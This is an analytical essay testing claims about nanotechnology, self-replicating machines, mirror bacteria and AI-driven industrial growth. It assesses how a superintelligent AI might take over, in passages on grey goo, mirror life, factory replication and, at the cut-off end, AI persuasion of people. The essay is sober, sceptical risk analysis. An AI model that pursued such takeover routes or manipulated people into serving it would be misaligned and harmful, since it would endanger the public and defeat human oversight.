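Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought a machine couldn't control chemical reactions atom by atom. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that the five to fifteen atoms around a reaction all move as it happens, so the machine would need a separate finger for each. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they wouldn't all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that a finger able to pick up an atom would bond to it and might not release it.

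Smalley also calculated that a single machine adding a billion atoms a second would take about 19 million years to assemble a mole of them, which for carbon is 12 grams. Making useful amounts would therefore require enormous numbers of machines.

In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that his proposals had never involved such fingers. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes don't need them, because it is enough to position one reactive molecule next to another.

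Smalley accepted the example but used it to argue against Drexler. He asked where an assembler that needs something like an enzyme would get it, and what would happen when one broke. He also argued that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't produce steel, copper or crystals of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would use computers, conveyors and positioning devices instead of enzymes, and would prevent most side reactions by keeping reactive molecules apart until they were in place.

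In his last letter, Smalley compared this plan to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He argued that reacting molecules have to follow a particular path through many dimensions of possible movement, and that simple mechanical motion can't steer them along it.

Smalley was wrong that enzymes can work only in water. Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov had shown in 1984 that some keep working in almost dry organic solvents, even at 100°C. But Smalley was right to ask what would replace the enzyme. The ribosome shows that positioning is enough for one reaction, between molecules that cells have already prepared to react, but it is not evidence about the reactions that would build diamond.

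There was already a little experimental evidence. Earlier in 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues had pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope into a silicon surface to remove a chosen atom, and had also put an atom back into an empty site, both without applying a voltage. This weakened Smalley's objection, but the researchers didn't know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip were arranged, so the tip was far from a reliable tool.

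### The National Research Council and Richard Jones

A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing in *A Matter of Size* (2006). It concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, or their error rates, speed and efficiency, even though theorists could calculate these. The committee didn't call molecular manufacturing impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments to test the models. That seems fair given the evidence in 2006.

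The physicist Richard Jones made a different objection in *Soft Machines* (2004) and later essays. He agrees that cells prove sophisticated machines can exist at this scale, but he thinks they prove it only for soft machines in water, where moving molecules constantly buffet everything and surfaces stick together. Proteins depend on both effects. Sticky surfaces help them fold and assemble, and many molecular motors use random motion for part of their movement. An engineer who uses rigid gears has to overcome both effects.

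Jones also raised specific problems with Drexler's designs:

- Atoms at the surface of a small crystal may rearrange themselves, so a gear might not keep the shape in the drawing.
- Tiny parts have a great deal of surface for their volume, and friction between them could produce too much heat.
- The inside of the factory has to be free of stray molecules, yet raw materials have to come in from a dirty world.

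Drexler's designs partly answer the objection about surfaces by capping the outer atoms with hydrogen, which leaves them no spare bonds. Friction may also be manageable. In 2000 John Cumings and Alex Zettl slid one carbon nanotube in and out of another and found very little friction. Contamination looks like the most serious problem, though how serious depends on the machine. A factory on a laboratory bench could use purified chemicals, but a machine operating in the open would have to purify its own, as a bacterium does, and would tolerate far fewer mistakes than a bacterium can.

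### Is flesh weak because its bonds are weak?

Yudkowsky argues that designed machines should outperform cells because proteins are held together weakly. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, proteins keep their folded shape mostly by "static cling", forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond and possibly a thousand times weaker. Evolution favoured proteins because a small change to a loosely held molecule often gives a slightly different molecule that still works, whereas a change to a tightly bonded one usually doesn't.

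Yudkowsky has described the machines he has in mind as "covalently bonded" equivalents of biology. A covalent bond is a strong bond in which atoms share electrons. In *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, the physicist who blogs as titotal objected that biology is already covalently bonded, since the backbone of every protein is a covalent chain. Yudkowsky replied that strength depends on the weakest joint. Bone, for example, splits along the many fault lines left when other tissues lay down its crystals piece by piece. The supplement makes the narrower, more accurate claim that strong bonds in proteins are too sparse to make the whole structure strong.

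The blogger bhauth made a more damaging criticism in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. "Strength" covers resistance to pulling, crushing and sudden blows, and a material can be good at one and bad at another. In large objects, all of these depend heavily on how cracks spread. Diamond splits easily along smooth planes. The thin, gas-grown diamond films that bhauth cites broke at a pull of 230 to 410 megapascals, while dragline silk, which is entirely protein, withstands about 1,100.

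Iron is another example. The supplement gives the bond between two iron atoms about the same energy as the bond between two carbon atoms, half an attojoule (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule). But separating a mole of iron into single atoms takes about 413 kilojoules. Each atom has eight nearest neighbours, and two atoms share each bond, so there are four bonds per atom. That makes about 0.17 attojoules per bond, a third of the supplement's figure. Steel is far tougher than diamond even though the bonds between iron atoms are weaker.

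Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for very small machines than these examples suggest, because small diamond parts could be much stronger than protein ones. A crack of depth *a* lowers the breaking stress of a brittle material to roughly *K*/√(π*a*), where *K* is the material's toughness, about 3.4 megapascals times the square root of a metre for diamond. A crack 40 micrometres deep lowers it to 300 megapascals, about what the films could bear. A machine one micrometre wide is too small to contain such a crack, and a crack 10 nanometres deep would leave a strength of about 19,000 megapascals. In 2018 Amit Banerjee and colleagues bent diamond needles a few hundred nanometres thick and estimated that they withstood around 90,000 megapascals.

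The two also disagree about why no animal has diamond bones. Yudkowsky suspects that enzymes could make diamond but that evolution never found the several simultaneous changes this would take. bhauth thinks the obstacle is chemical. Attaching a carbon atom to one that already has three neighbours fixed in place requires a highly reactive intermediate, and enzymes can't stabilise the ones needed for diamond. Bone mineral is much easier for a cell to make because its ingredients dissolve in water and proteins can carry them. In the comments, a reader who had first thought an enzyme might make diamond came to agree that it would be very hard.

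bhauth has the better of this argument. Some enzymes do handle reactive fragments with unpaired electrons, so an absolute "never" goes too far, but Yudkowsky offers no reaction that would do the job. That weakens the route favoured by Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose using ribosomes to make protein tools that would in turn build with stronger materials. Proteins do help to make bone and wood, but with much gentler chemistry than diamond needs.

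### A red blood cell on paper

In 1998 Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, which the supplement uses to show how far biology is from its limits. The device is a sphere one micrometre wide with a pressure tank of diamond or corundum. Freitas estimated that the tank could withstand 100,000 atmospheres, but he planned to fill it to only 1,000. The device would run on glucose from the blood and carry sensors and a computer built from sliding rods. He calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit of volume as natural red cells, enough to let someone hold their breath for about four hours.

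The tank is the most believable part. By the standard formula for a thick-walled sphere, a tank made of diamond as weak as the worst of bhauth's films would still hold 1,000 atmospheres if its walls took up a little under half of its volume. Its advantage over haemoglobin would shrink but remain very large. The pumps, the rod computer and the device's behaviour in real blood are far less certain. Freitas assumed that the body would tolerate the device's surface because some medical implants have diamond-like coatings, but an implant stays in one place, while a dose of these devices would send vast numbers of particles through the blood for hours.

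The calculation supports the superiority claim for one measure, oxygen carried per unit of volume, if somebody can build the device, but it doesn't show that anybody can. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Freitas's exact design probably wouldn't work. They argue only that some replacement for red cells could do hundreds of times better, which may be true, though no organism demonstrates it.

The four-hour breath is also less remarkable than the factor of 236. In 2020 Nicola Quick and colleagues reported that a Cuvier's beaked whale had stayed underwater for 3 hours and 42 minutes. It did this with ordinary haemoglobin, helped by large oxygen stores in its muscles and probably by a slow metabolism. Evolution could not produce a diamond tank, but where long dives mattered it produced much of the same benefit by other means.

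### Experiments on diamond and silicon

In the early 2000s Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to develop mechanosynthesis on diamond. Most of its work was computational. A 2004 paper by David Mann and colleagues simulated a cage-shaped tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The carbon pair stayed stuck to the tool as it pulled away four times out of five when the tip had germanium atoms, and every time when it had silicon atoms. Smalley's opponents had found his sticky-fingers problem in their own simulations. A later simulation predicted that the germanium tool would succeed every time.

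Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had criticised such proposals but agreed to test them. He began around 2008 and gave up on diamond after ten months, with only a few blurred images of its surface. The microscope tip has to be atomically sharp, and it often gets damaged. On silicon, an experimenter can restore the tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so each repair meant moving the tip to a metal sample and back. Moriarty's team switched to silicon and flipped pairs of surface atoms back and forth by mechanical force.

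The next big advance came from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. The company uses a variant of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally maps a surface by moving a sharp metal tip over it and measuring the tiny current across the gap. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) replaced the sharp tip with a silicon chip whose flat top, tens of nanometres across, is the building site. Molecules scattered on the opposite surface act as both microscope tips and tools. Each has three legs, a rigid cage and a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine.

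To remove a hydrogen atom from the building site, the team follows these steps:

1. Scan the site with one of the molecules to see where its atoms are.
2. Raise the voltage until the iodine comes off, which leaves a carbon atom with an unpaired electron, eager to react.
3. Line that carbon up with the chosen hydrogen atom and set the voltage to zero.
4. Bring the two sides together, going 50 picometres deeper at each attempt (a third of the length of a carbon–carbon bond), until the hydrogen jumps across.
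5. Pull back and inspect the site with a fresh molecule.

The transfer worked in 27 of 28 trials at 4.4 degrees above absolute zero. Barrera and colleagues calculated that a large energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks the transfer while the two sides are far apart, but that the barrier shrinks as they approach and finally disappears. So for this reaction, pushing the molecules together does make them react in the intended way.

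Adding atoms is harder than removing them, because the tool has to release them. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) pressed the same tool against bare silicon. It left its carbon pair behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and often it pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then shortened the tool's legs and replaced the germanium atom in its cage with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to remove about ten silicon atoms in an L shape. When one operation left a loose atom on the surface, they removed that too.

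In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) made placement reliable by preparing the site. They covered the silicon with hydrogen and used voltage pulses to uncover two silicon atoms where they wanted the carbon to go. They drew an X with nine pairs of carbon atoms. They also added second pairs on top of earlier ones, forming chains of four carbon atoms.

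| Step in building two four-carbon chains | Successes | Rate | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% | 83% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 70% |

The low rate in the last row is based on only five failures, so chance may explain part of the drop. But the same wrong product appeared more than once at this step, and both explanations Cowie and colleagues suggest involve the neighbouring chain. Crowding may become a bigger problem as structures grow.

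Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a review written for people interested in cryonics, concludes that the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems have turned out to be design problems in these systems rather than fundamental barriers. This is correct, and it settles the central dispute of 2003 largely in Drexler's favour. These results are a better existence proof for mechanosynthesis than any ribosome, much as Lilienthal's glides were better evidence than birds that wings could carry a person.

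They still prove possible only a small part of what Drexler proposed. The longest chain has four carbon atoms, nobody has built diamond this way, and each tool works only once. The reactive carbon lasts because the chamber is extremely cold and almost empty, which fits bhauth's argument that such chemistry needs large equipment around it. According to Biostasis, conference abstracts suggest the company will next try fragments that also contain hydrogen. Those are harder to place because they have to point the right way.

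### Errors that add up

If each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time, a sequence of 100 steps with no correction succeeds about 0.07 per cent of the time. Errors compound in the same way in cells, but cells succeed much more often.

| Process | Errors per step | Chance of 100 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a carbon pair at 93% | 1 in 14 | 0.07% |
| Removing silicon, with no failures in 163 attempts | Probably below 1 in 50 | Probably above 13% |
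| Ribosome adding amino acids | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 90–99% |
| Cell copying DNA, after repair | Around 1 in a billion | More than 99.99% |

The ribosome is accurate partly because it checks each carrier molecule twice. The carrier first has to match the RNA. The ribosome then uses chemical fuel, and a badly matched carrier has a second chance to fall off. If each check lets through one in 100 wrong carriers, the two together let through one in 10,000. Some errors remain, but many proteins still work with a wrong amino acid, and cells destroy many of those that don't.

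The same idea could work in mechanosynthesis, because the microscope shows the result of each step. If the operators could repair nine failures in ten, the error rate would fall from 7 per cent to 0.7 per cent, and half of 100-step sequences would succeed. That would still not be enough for Drexler's gear. Placing its 3,500 atoms two at a time would take 1,750 steps, and an even chance of getting them all right requires no more than one uncorrected error in about 2,500 steps.

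Speed is a further obstacle. A cube of diamond one micrometre wide, the size of a small bacterium, contains about 180 billion atoms. A single tool placing one pair of atoms a second would take about 2,800 years to build it. Larger products would require huge numbers of tools working in parallel, which is one reason Drexler's plans involve machines that help build more machines.

### Can thinking replace experiment?

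Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to develop this technology mostly by thinking. The Ottawa results give that view some support. Theorists had proposed cage-shaped tools containing germanium two decades earlier, and the researchers predicted from bond energies that swapping germanium for carbon would make a tool better at removing silicon. The tool worked in all 163 attempts, and a better theorist might have designed it sooner.

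The same papers also include a failed prediction. When a tool pulls away after delivering its carbon, either the tool's germanium–carbon bond breaks and the carbon stays in place, or the new silicon–carbon bond breaks and the tool takes the carbon back. Cowie and colleagues calculated energies of 5.200 electronvolts for the germanium bond and 5.139 for the silicon bond, so the silicon bond should break slightly more easily. In most attempts, however, the germanium bond broke. The calculation used simplified models of the real surfaces, and the method can't reliably predict such small differences, even though whether the tool works at all depends on them.

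A superintelligence could use better methods, but it would still need approximations, because exact calculations for many interacting electrons require an infeasible amount of computation as the number of atoms grows. Experiments are the usual way to find out which approximations to trust. Protein folding is an encouraging precedent, because AI systems now predict most folds well, but they learned to do so from well over a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had already measured. For mechanosynthesis, the three Ottawa papers report only several hundred reactions.

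Moriarty's ten months would have been harder to avoid by thinking alone. His difficulty was repairing a microscope tip, which there was no reason to include in the simulations of carbon placement. A cleverer experimenter might have started with silicon, which Moriarty later switched to, but would probably have learned of the problem from someone who had encountered it.

Machines can take over some of the laboratory work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Hundreds of automated microscopes could gather in days the data that one team collects in a year. Damian Allis, a chemist on the Ottawa team, wrote in a post quoted by Future Timeline (2026) that he had worked on the theory for more than 22 years before he could report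 such experiments. That delay is little guide to how long a large and well-run effort would take, because for most of that time hardly anybody was trying.

The equipment matters as much as the time for the danger claim. An AI following the Ottawa route would need vacuum chambers, liquid helium or nitrogen, custom-made molecules, and people or robots to handle them. It would depend on all of these until its products could work without them. The protein route requires much less, since many laboratories can already order DNA and make proteins from it, but nobody has shown that this route leads to diamond.

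## Microbes and self-replicating machines

Drexler proposed machines that build more machines, and microbes show how fast such copying can be. According to the notes in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, many algae double in ten to twenty hours, and one recently developed strain takes just over two. The bacterium *E. coli* can divide every twenty minutes in warm, rich broth, and the marine bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* takes less than ten.

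### Von Neumann's replicator

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine needs in order to build a copy of itself. The difficulty is that a machine containing a complete plan of itself seems to need a plan of the plan, and so on forever. Von Neumann got around this by using the plan twice. His replicator has four parts:

1. A constructor, which builds whatever machine a plan describes.
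2. A copier, which duplicates a plan without interpreting it.
3. A controller, which runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the new plan into the new machine.
4. A plan, which describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself.

Von Neumann described his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA, but cells turned out to work in much the same way. Ribosomes build proteins from the instructions in genes, while enzymes copy the DNA regardless of what it codes for. Copying errors pass to descendants, so a replicator of this kind can evolve.

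Von Neumann imagined his machine surrounded by ready-made parts, and admitted that this assumption had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half. Engineers still haven't solved that half. In 2005 Victor Zykov and colleagues demonstrated a four-cube robot that could assemble a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes, but people had to supply finished cubes containing motors and processors. The RepRap 3D printer can print many of its own plastic parts, but its owner has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble it.

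Engineers say a replicator has *closure* if it can make everything it needs from its surroundings. *E. coli* comes close, since it can grow on sugar, ammonium and a few salts and make about 4,000 kinds of protein from them. A robot that made its own computer chips would need a chip factory, along with everything the factory needs. The industrial economy as a whole is the only artificial system that makes all its own parts from raw materials, and people still do much of the work.

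### Ninety-nine doublings

In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that all living things together contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. A small bacterium weighs about a picogram, a trillionth of a gram. The number of doublings that would take one picogram to 550 billion tonnes is

*n* = log₂(5.5 × 10¹⁷ g / 10⁻¹² g) = log₂(5.5 × 10²⁹) ≈ 99.

| Replicator | Doubling time | Time for 99 doublings |
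|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in rich broth | 20 minutes | 33 hours |
| Machine of the kind Drexler proposed, by the supplement's figure | 1 hour | 4.1 days |
| Typical alga | 15 hours | 62 days |

The result hardly depends on the starting and final weights. Only about a seventh of a bacterium's weight is carbon, and correcting for that adds three doublings. If the world contained twice as much living carbon, the replicator that doubles every hour would need one more hour.

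Most of the growth also comes at the end. After 50 doublings the population weighs 1.1 kilograms. The hourly replicator has only a thousandth as much carbon as all life on Earth ten hours before it matches the total.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that calculations like this one treat replicators as immortal, whereas real ones would probably wear out, or switch to other work once there were plenty of them. Wear makes little difference. Suppose each machine makes one copy an hour and breaks after its third. The population then grows each hour by a factor of *x*, where 1/*x* + 1/*x*² + 1/*x*³ = 1, so *x* ≈ 1.84. The 99 doublings take 4.7 days instead of 4.1, and the population fails to grow only if each machine breaks after its first copy.

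### What stops microbes

In more than three billion years, bacteria have never taken over the world in 33 hours, so the obstacles must be severe, but they may not all apply to machines. Freitas discussed most of them in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). "Ecophagy" is his word for replicators consuming the living world.

Energy is the most basic limit. By Freitas's figures, all the photosynthesis on Earth captures about 120 billion tonnes of carbon a year, so plants and algae would need more than four and a half years to build up 550 billion tonnes even if nothing died. Machines with collectors as good as solar panels could grow faster, but the Earth's fixed area would still limit how much sunlight they could collect. Picogram machines a micron across would cover the whole planet in a single layer after about 89 doublings,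 and would then weigh less than a thousandth of 550 billion tonnes. After that, growth powered by sunlight would be linear.

Drexler estimated that making a kilogram of diamondoid product would take about 100 megajoules. At that rate, if the machines covered land and sea and used a fifth of all the sunlight, the remaining growth would take about 18 days. Eating plants would help for a while, but Freitas estimates that the vegetation on a square metre of land stores only about as much energy as ten days of sunshine.

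The supply of chemical elements is another limit. Algae in much of the open ocean run short of iron. Machines would need different elements, in proportions that could be even harder to obtain. Freitas found that three of Drexler's component designs contained 19 to 41 times as much sulphur, by weight, as living things do. Two of them were more than half silicon, which is common in rock but almost absent from air and flesh. Engineers could choose other designs, but the replicators that Yudkowsky describes have to get their materials from air, so they could use little besides carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. The computer scientist Hal Finney, in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), called it "pretty questionable" whether anyone could build a replicator from those four alone.

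Predators and viruses also limit the spread of living things. Viruses kill about a fifth of the ocean's bacteria every day, and single-celled predators eat many of the rest. A diamond machine would have no natural enemies, so it would escape this limit most clearly. It would have more trouble escaping the limits of diet. The fastest bacteria grow fast only on certain foods, at the right temperature and acidity, and a machine able to digest wood, shells and leaves would need equipment for each. Copying the extra equipment would take time, which is the trade-off between generality and speed that Szabo suspected.

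Distance also limits how quickly self-replicating machines could spread. Freitas assumed that tiny machines would drift on the wind at about 10 metres per second. At that speed, the descendants of a single machine would take 23 days to reach the other side of the world.

### Freitas's estimates and the correction

Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tough artificial bacteria might spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. People called this the "grey goo" problem. Freitas estimated how fast it could happen, at first ignoring every limit except copying speed. A machine of 70 million atoms, with two arms each making a million placements a second, might copy itself in 100 seconds, and its descendants could consume all life in about two hours.

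He thought waste heat would slow them down far more than anything else. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, and by his simplified model, an Earth 4°C warmer would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it does now. He put the mass of all living matter at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, and converting it at 100 megajoules per kilogram would release 5 × 10²³ joules. Releasing that much energy at 10¹⁶ watts would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. Faster replicators would heat the planet further, and people would notice them sooner. He concluded that careful monitoring would detect every scenario he had examined in time for a defence using equally advanced nanotechnology.

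Freitas's figure of 20 months depends heavily on how he set up the calculation. Drexler's 100 megajoules is for each kilogram of finished machine, and Freitas thought that only 23 per cent of living matter could become machines. If we count only the energy needed for the finished machines, and use the newer estimate of 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living matter, the time falls to about two months. Chemistry that used less energy would shorten it further. Freitas reports that plants use 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and that Drexler thought 0.1 might be possible in theory. Machines running on sunlight would largely avoid the heat limit, because that sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway.

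Finney quickly objected that Freitas gave the defenders a worldwide immune system able to check every cell on the planet, while the attackers "can't manage to operate even as efficiently as green plants". Yudkowsky quoted this and agreed with it in a May 2000 message. The objection is fair, but someone who assumes near-perfect attackers should likewise explain why nobody has near-perfect defences.

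Twenty-five years later, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a different result from the same paper, that airborne machines living on sunlight and air could black out the sky in less than three days. They no longer treat this estimate as a limit because of its mistake about radiation. Some of its other assumptions err in the opposite direction, so they call it "more like a middling estimate". They suggest that the true minimum, starting from one replicator, might be three hours or thirty days, but is almost surely not three years.

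Three hours is too short, because the machines would have to travel at nearly 7,000 kilometres per hour to reach the far side of the world in that time. That is faster than Freitas thought possible even for swarms that joined together into larger craft. Thirty days is much more consistent with the limits on wind and sunlight. All these figures describe how fast a machine would spread if somebody could build it, and they are not evidence that anybody can.

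### Does life itself count as grey goo?

The blogger bhauth thinks nobody can. He defines the machines in question as microscopic self-replicators that differ from all known life in some basic way that makes them superior. He then takes the proposed differences one at a time and argues that each fails:

- Metal parts would corrode, and a replicator would struggle to find enough metal.
- Without liquid inside, small parts would stick together. A vacuum would leak, and pumping it out would take too much energy.
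- Hotter machines couldn't use flexible catalysts, because the weak bonds that let a catalyst change shape don't survive the heat.
- A machine with a diamond shell has no obvious way to open it in order to divide.
- Robot arms would still need enzymes to supply their energy and raw materials, so they would only duplicate what a cell does already.

He thinks an engineer who solved all these problems would have designed a cell. He adds that only this worry is a waste of time, and that a superintelligent AI might well find other ways to take over.

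Some readers replied that bhauth had not dealt with the counterarguments in *Nanosystems*. Drexler's machines would place molecules mechanically, so they would need selective catalysts less. The experiments in Ottawa support Drexler on that point, but they took place at very low temperatures in a large vacuum chamber, so they don't resolve bhauth's objection about a machine that has to maintain its own vacuum while operating outdoors.

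Another reader compared bhauth's case to the old proofs that heavier-than-air flight was impossible, and said that life is already an example of grey goo covering a planet. This is true in a sense. Cyanobacteria began filling the air with oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, and oxygen was poisonous to many of the organisms around them. But bhauth's definition excludes anything that works the way life does, so life is not an existence proof on his terms.

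The disagreement is partly about how to define grey goo, and the definition determines what the evidence supports. If grey goo means any replicator that spreads over the planet, natural organisms show that it is possible, but they took many millions of years to spread and were subject to the limits that still constrain bacteria. If it means a replicator free of those limits, there is no natural example. Several readers said that the distinction hardly matters for AI risk, since an AI could cause a disaster with something much closer to ordinary biology.

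### Mirror-image bacteria

One example might be a mirror bacterium, an ordinary bacterium reversed left to right. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule.

A mirror bacterium is closer to its natural model than any other proposed machine. The forces that govern chemistry treat mirror images alike, apart from a difference far too small to matter to a cell, so a mirror bacterium with mirror-image food should grow just as the original does. It resembles the original even more closely than Roca-Royes's table resembled its twin. It is also easy to explain why evolution hasn't produced one. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confronting risks of mirror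 life* that evolution works in small steps and can't reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

A mirror bacterium would be no better than the original at anything, but its surroundings would give it an advantage, because other organisms recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. Adamala and colleagues, a group of 38 scientists, warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might respond only weakly to mirror bacteria, that the viruses that attack bacteria could not infect them, and that many predators might be unable to consume them. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Most of its members had been sceptical at first, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, but they now think nobody should.

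A mirror bacterium's main natural disadvantage would be finding food. Many nutrients, including common sugars, occur in only one of two mirror-image forms, and the bacterium would find many of them hard to use. Adamala and colleagues think it could find enough nutrients that are identical to their mirror images in a wide range of environments, including inside possible hosts. Their direct evidence about immunity comes from isolated mirror proteins, which resist the processing that normally alerts the immune system and don't reliably provoke antibodies. They infer from such parts how a whole organism would fare.

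Natural invaders show that the general worry is reasonable. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated that a fungal disease spread by trade had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of them presumed extinct. But that disease is confined to amphibians, and no known infection threatens both plants and animals on a scale close to what the warning describes.

Critics have questioned both the size of the danger and its timing. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that the chemist David Perrin thought the article exaggerated the danger compared with the technical report behind it. He wanted more discussion of how well the immune system could respond, how complicated it is for a microbe to cause disease, and how many drugs might still work. But WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that only a few antibiotics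 would work, because most depend on the handedness of their targets.

In Cara (2026), *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, the materials scientist Richard Robinson says researchers are nowhere near combining mirror enzymes, membranes and genetic material into a living system, and that nobody knows whether such an organism could survive outside a controlled environment. The first point doesn't contradict the warning, which also described mirror life as at least a decade away. Perrin's objections matter more, because they concern what would happen if somebody succeeded. Researchers can study many of them using mirror molecules, without creating anything that reproduces.

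Policy on mirror bacteria has moved quickly, although no one has created them yet. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* recounts that some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in February 2019 to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a leading candidate. By 2026, several American funders had ruled out paying for attempts to create them, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found no research group known to be trying. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for international red lines well before such organisms become feasible, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is preparing recommendations on where to draw those lines.

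Almost everyone wants research on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, to continue. The disagreement is over where research should stop. WHO notes that some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome. The chemist Ting Zhu, whose own field is at stake, called for efforts to bridge the two sides in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025). GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel where the adviser Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework.

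*A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that rules for other dangerous technologies can tolerate some cheating because people can limit the damage afterwards, but that this may not be true of mirror life. For now the best protection is that nobody bent on mass harm could do the long and expensive basic research alone, so the rest of the world can help by not doing it. AI that could do much of that research would weaken this protection, though somebody would still have to do the laboratory work. In November 2026, RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* still estimated that scientists might need ten to thirty years to create mirror life. That estimate could prove too long if AI speeds up biology as much as it has sped up mathematics.

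### Factories that build factories

Self-replication can also happen at larger scales. Since 2025, researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, have argued that AI could set off an "industrial explosion", in which robots and factories build more robots and factories with little or no human labour. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, describes three phases in which AI systems first direct human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally atomically precise manufacturing takes over. It also discusses the case for an industrial economy that eventually doubles every week.

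In an interview with Forethought, the physicist Damon Binder discusses estimates based on existing industry. They use input-output tables, which record how much steel, electricity, machinery and other inputs each industry uses to make its products. He calculates that if labour were free, the economy could double about once a year, even on conservative assumptions and with heavy regulation. A cruder calculation gives a similar result. A country's buildings and equipment are typically worth about three times its yearly output, so if all output went into making more of them, they would double in about two years. Excluding houses and other things that robots don't need brings the doubling time closer to one year.

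This estimate is better supported than any for grey goo, because the industrial economy can already produce all of its own equipment and materials. It lacks only a robot that can do all the work people do in it.

The case for doubling in days or weeks relies more on biology. A population of fruit flies can double its total weight in one to three days, which proves that something as complex as a fly, with eyes, wings and a brain, can copy itself very quickly from rotting fruit. But a fly weighs about a milligram, and larger animals breed more slowly. The shortest time in which a species' population can double rises roughly with the fourth root of body weight. A 50-kilogram robot weighs 50 million times as much as a fly, and the fourth root of that is 84, so a doubling time of two days for the fly scales to about five and a half months for the robot. Real animals of that size are slower. Six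 white-tailed deer released into a fenced reserve in Michigan in 1928 had become about 160 within six years, doubling roughly every fifteen months.

So the biological precedent for machines of a useful size is close to Binder's annual figure, and the weekly figure requires very small machines or a way around the scaling. A fly also starts with rich food that plants have already made, while an industry that runs on sunlight has to build its own collectors. On an Indian roof, a solar panel takes about 161 days to return the energy used to make it. If all that output went into making more panels, their number would double every 112 days. To double every week, panels would have to return their energy in ten days, sixteen times faster. Algae also collect sunlight and can double far faster than that, but they grow as single cells in water.

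Waste heat would eventually limit a fast-growing industry too. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power. Freitas's 4°C of warming corresponds to about 500 times that, or nine doublings. An industry that ran on nuclear or fusion power and doubled every year would reach that level in nine years, and one that doubled every week would reach it in about two months. Solar power would avoid most of the extra heat but would need a great deal of land or sea.

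People would see this kind of replicator coming, since it would need mines, power stations and factories, but seeing it might not be enough to stop it. If a country had a fifth of the world's industry and doubled it every year, while industry elsewhere didn't grow, it would match the rest of the world combined after two years.

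## Human and animal manipulators as evidence for AI persuasion

An AI that could talk people into working for it would not at first need its own replicators or robots. *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) reports a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. People who find this plausible can point to many existing manipulators, from cult leaders to fungi that send ants to their deaths. These manipulators work through very different channels, and an AI has access to only some of them.

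### Fungi, cuckoos and a red rod

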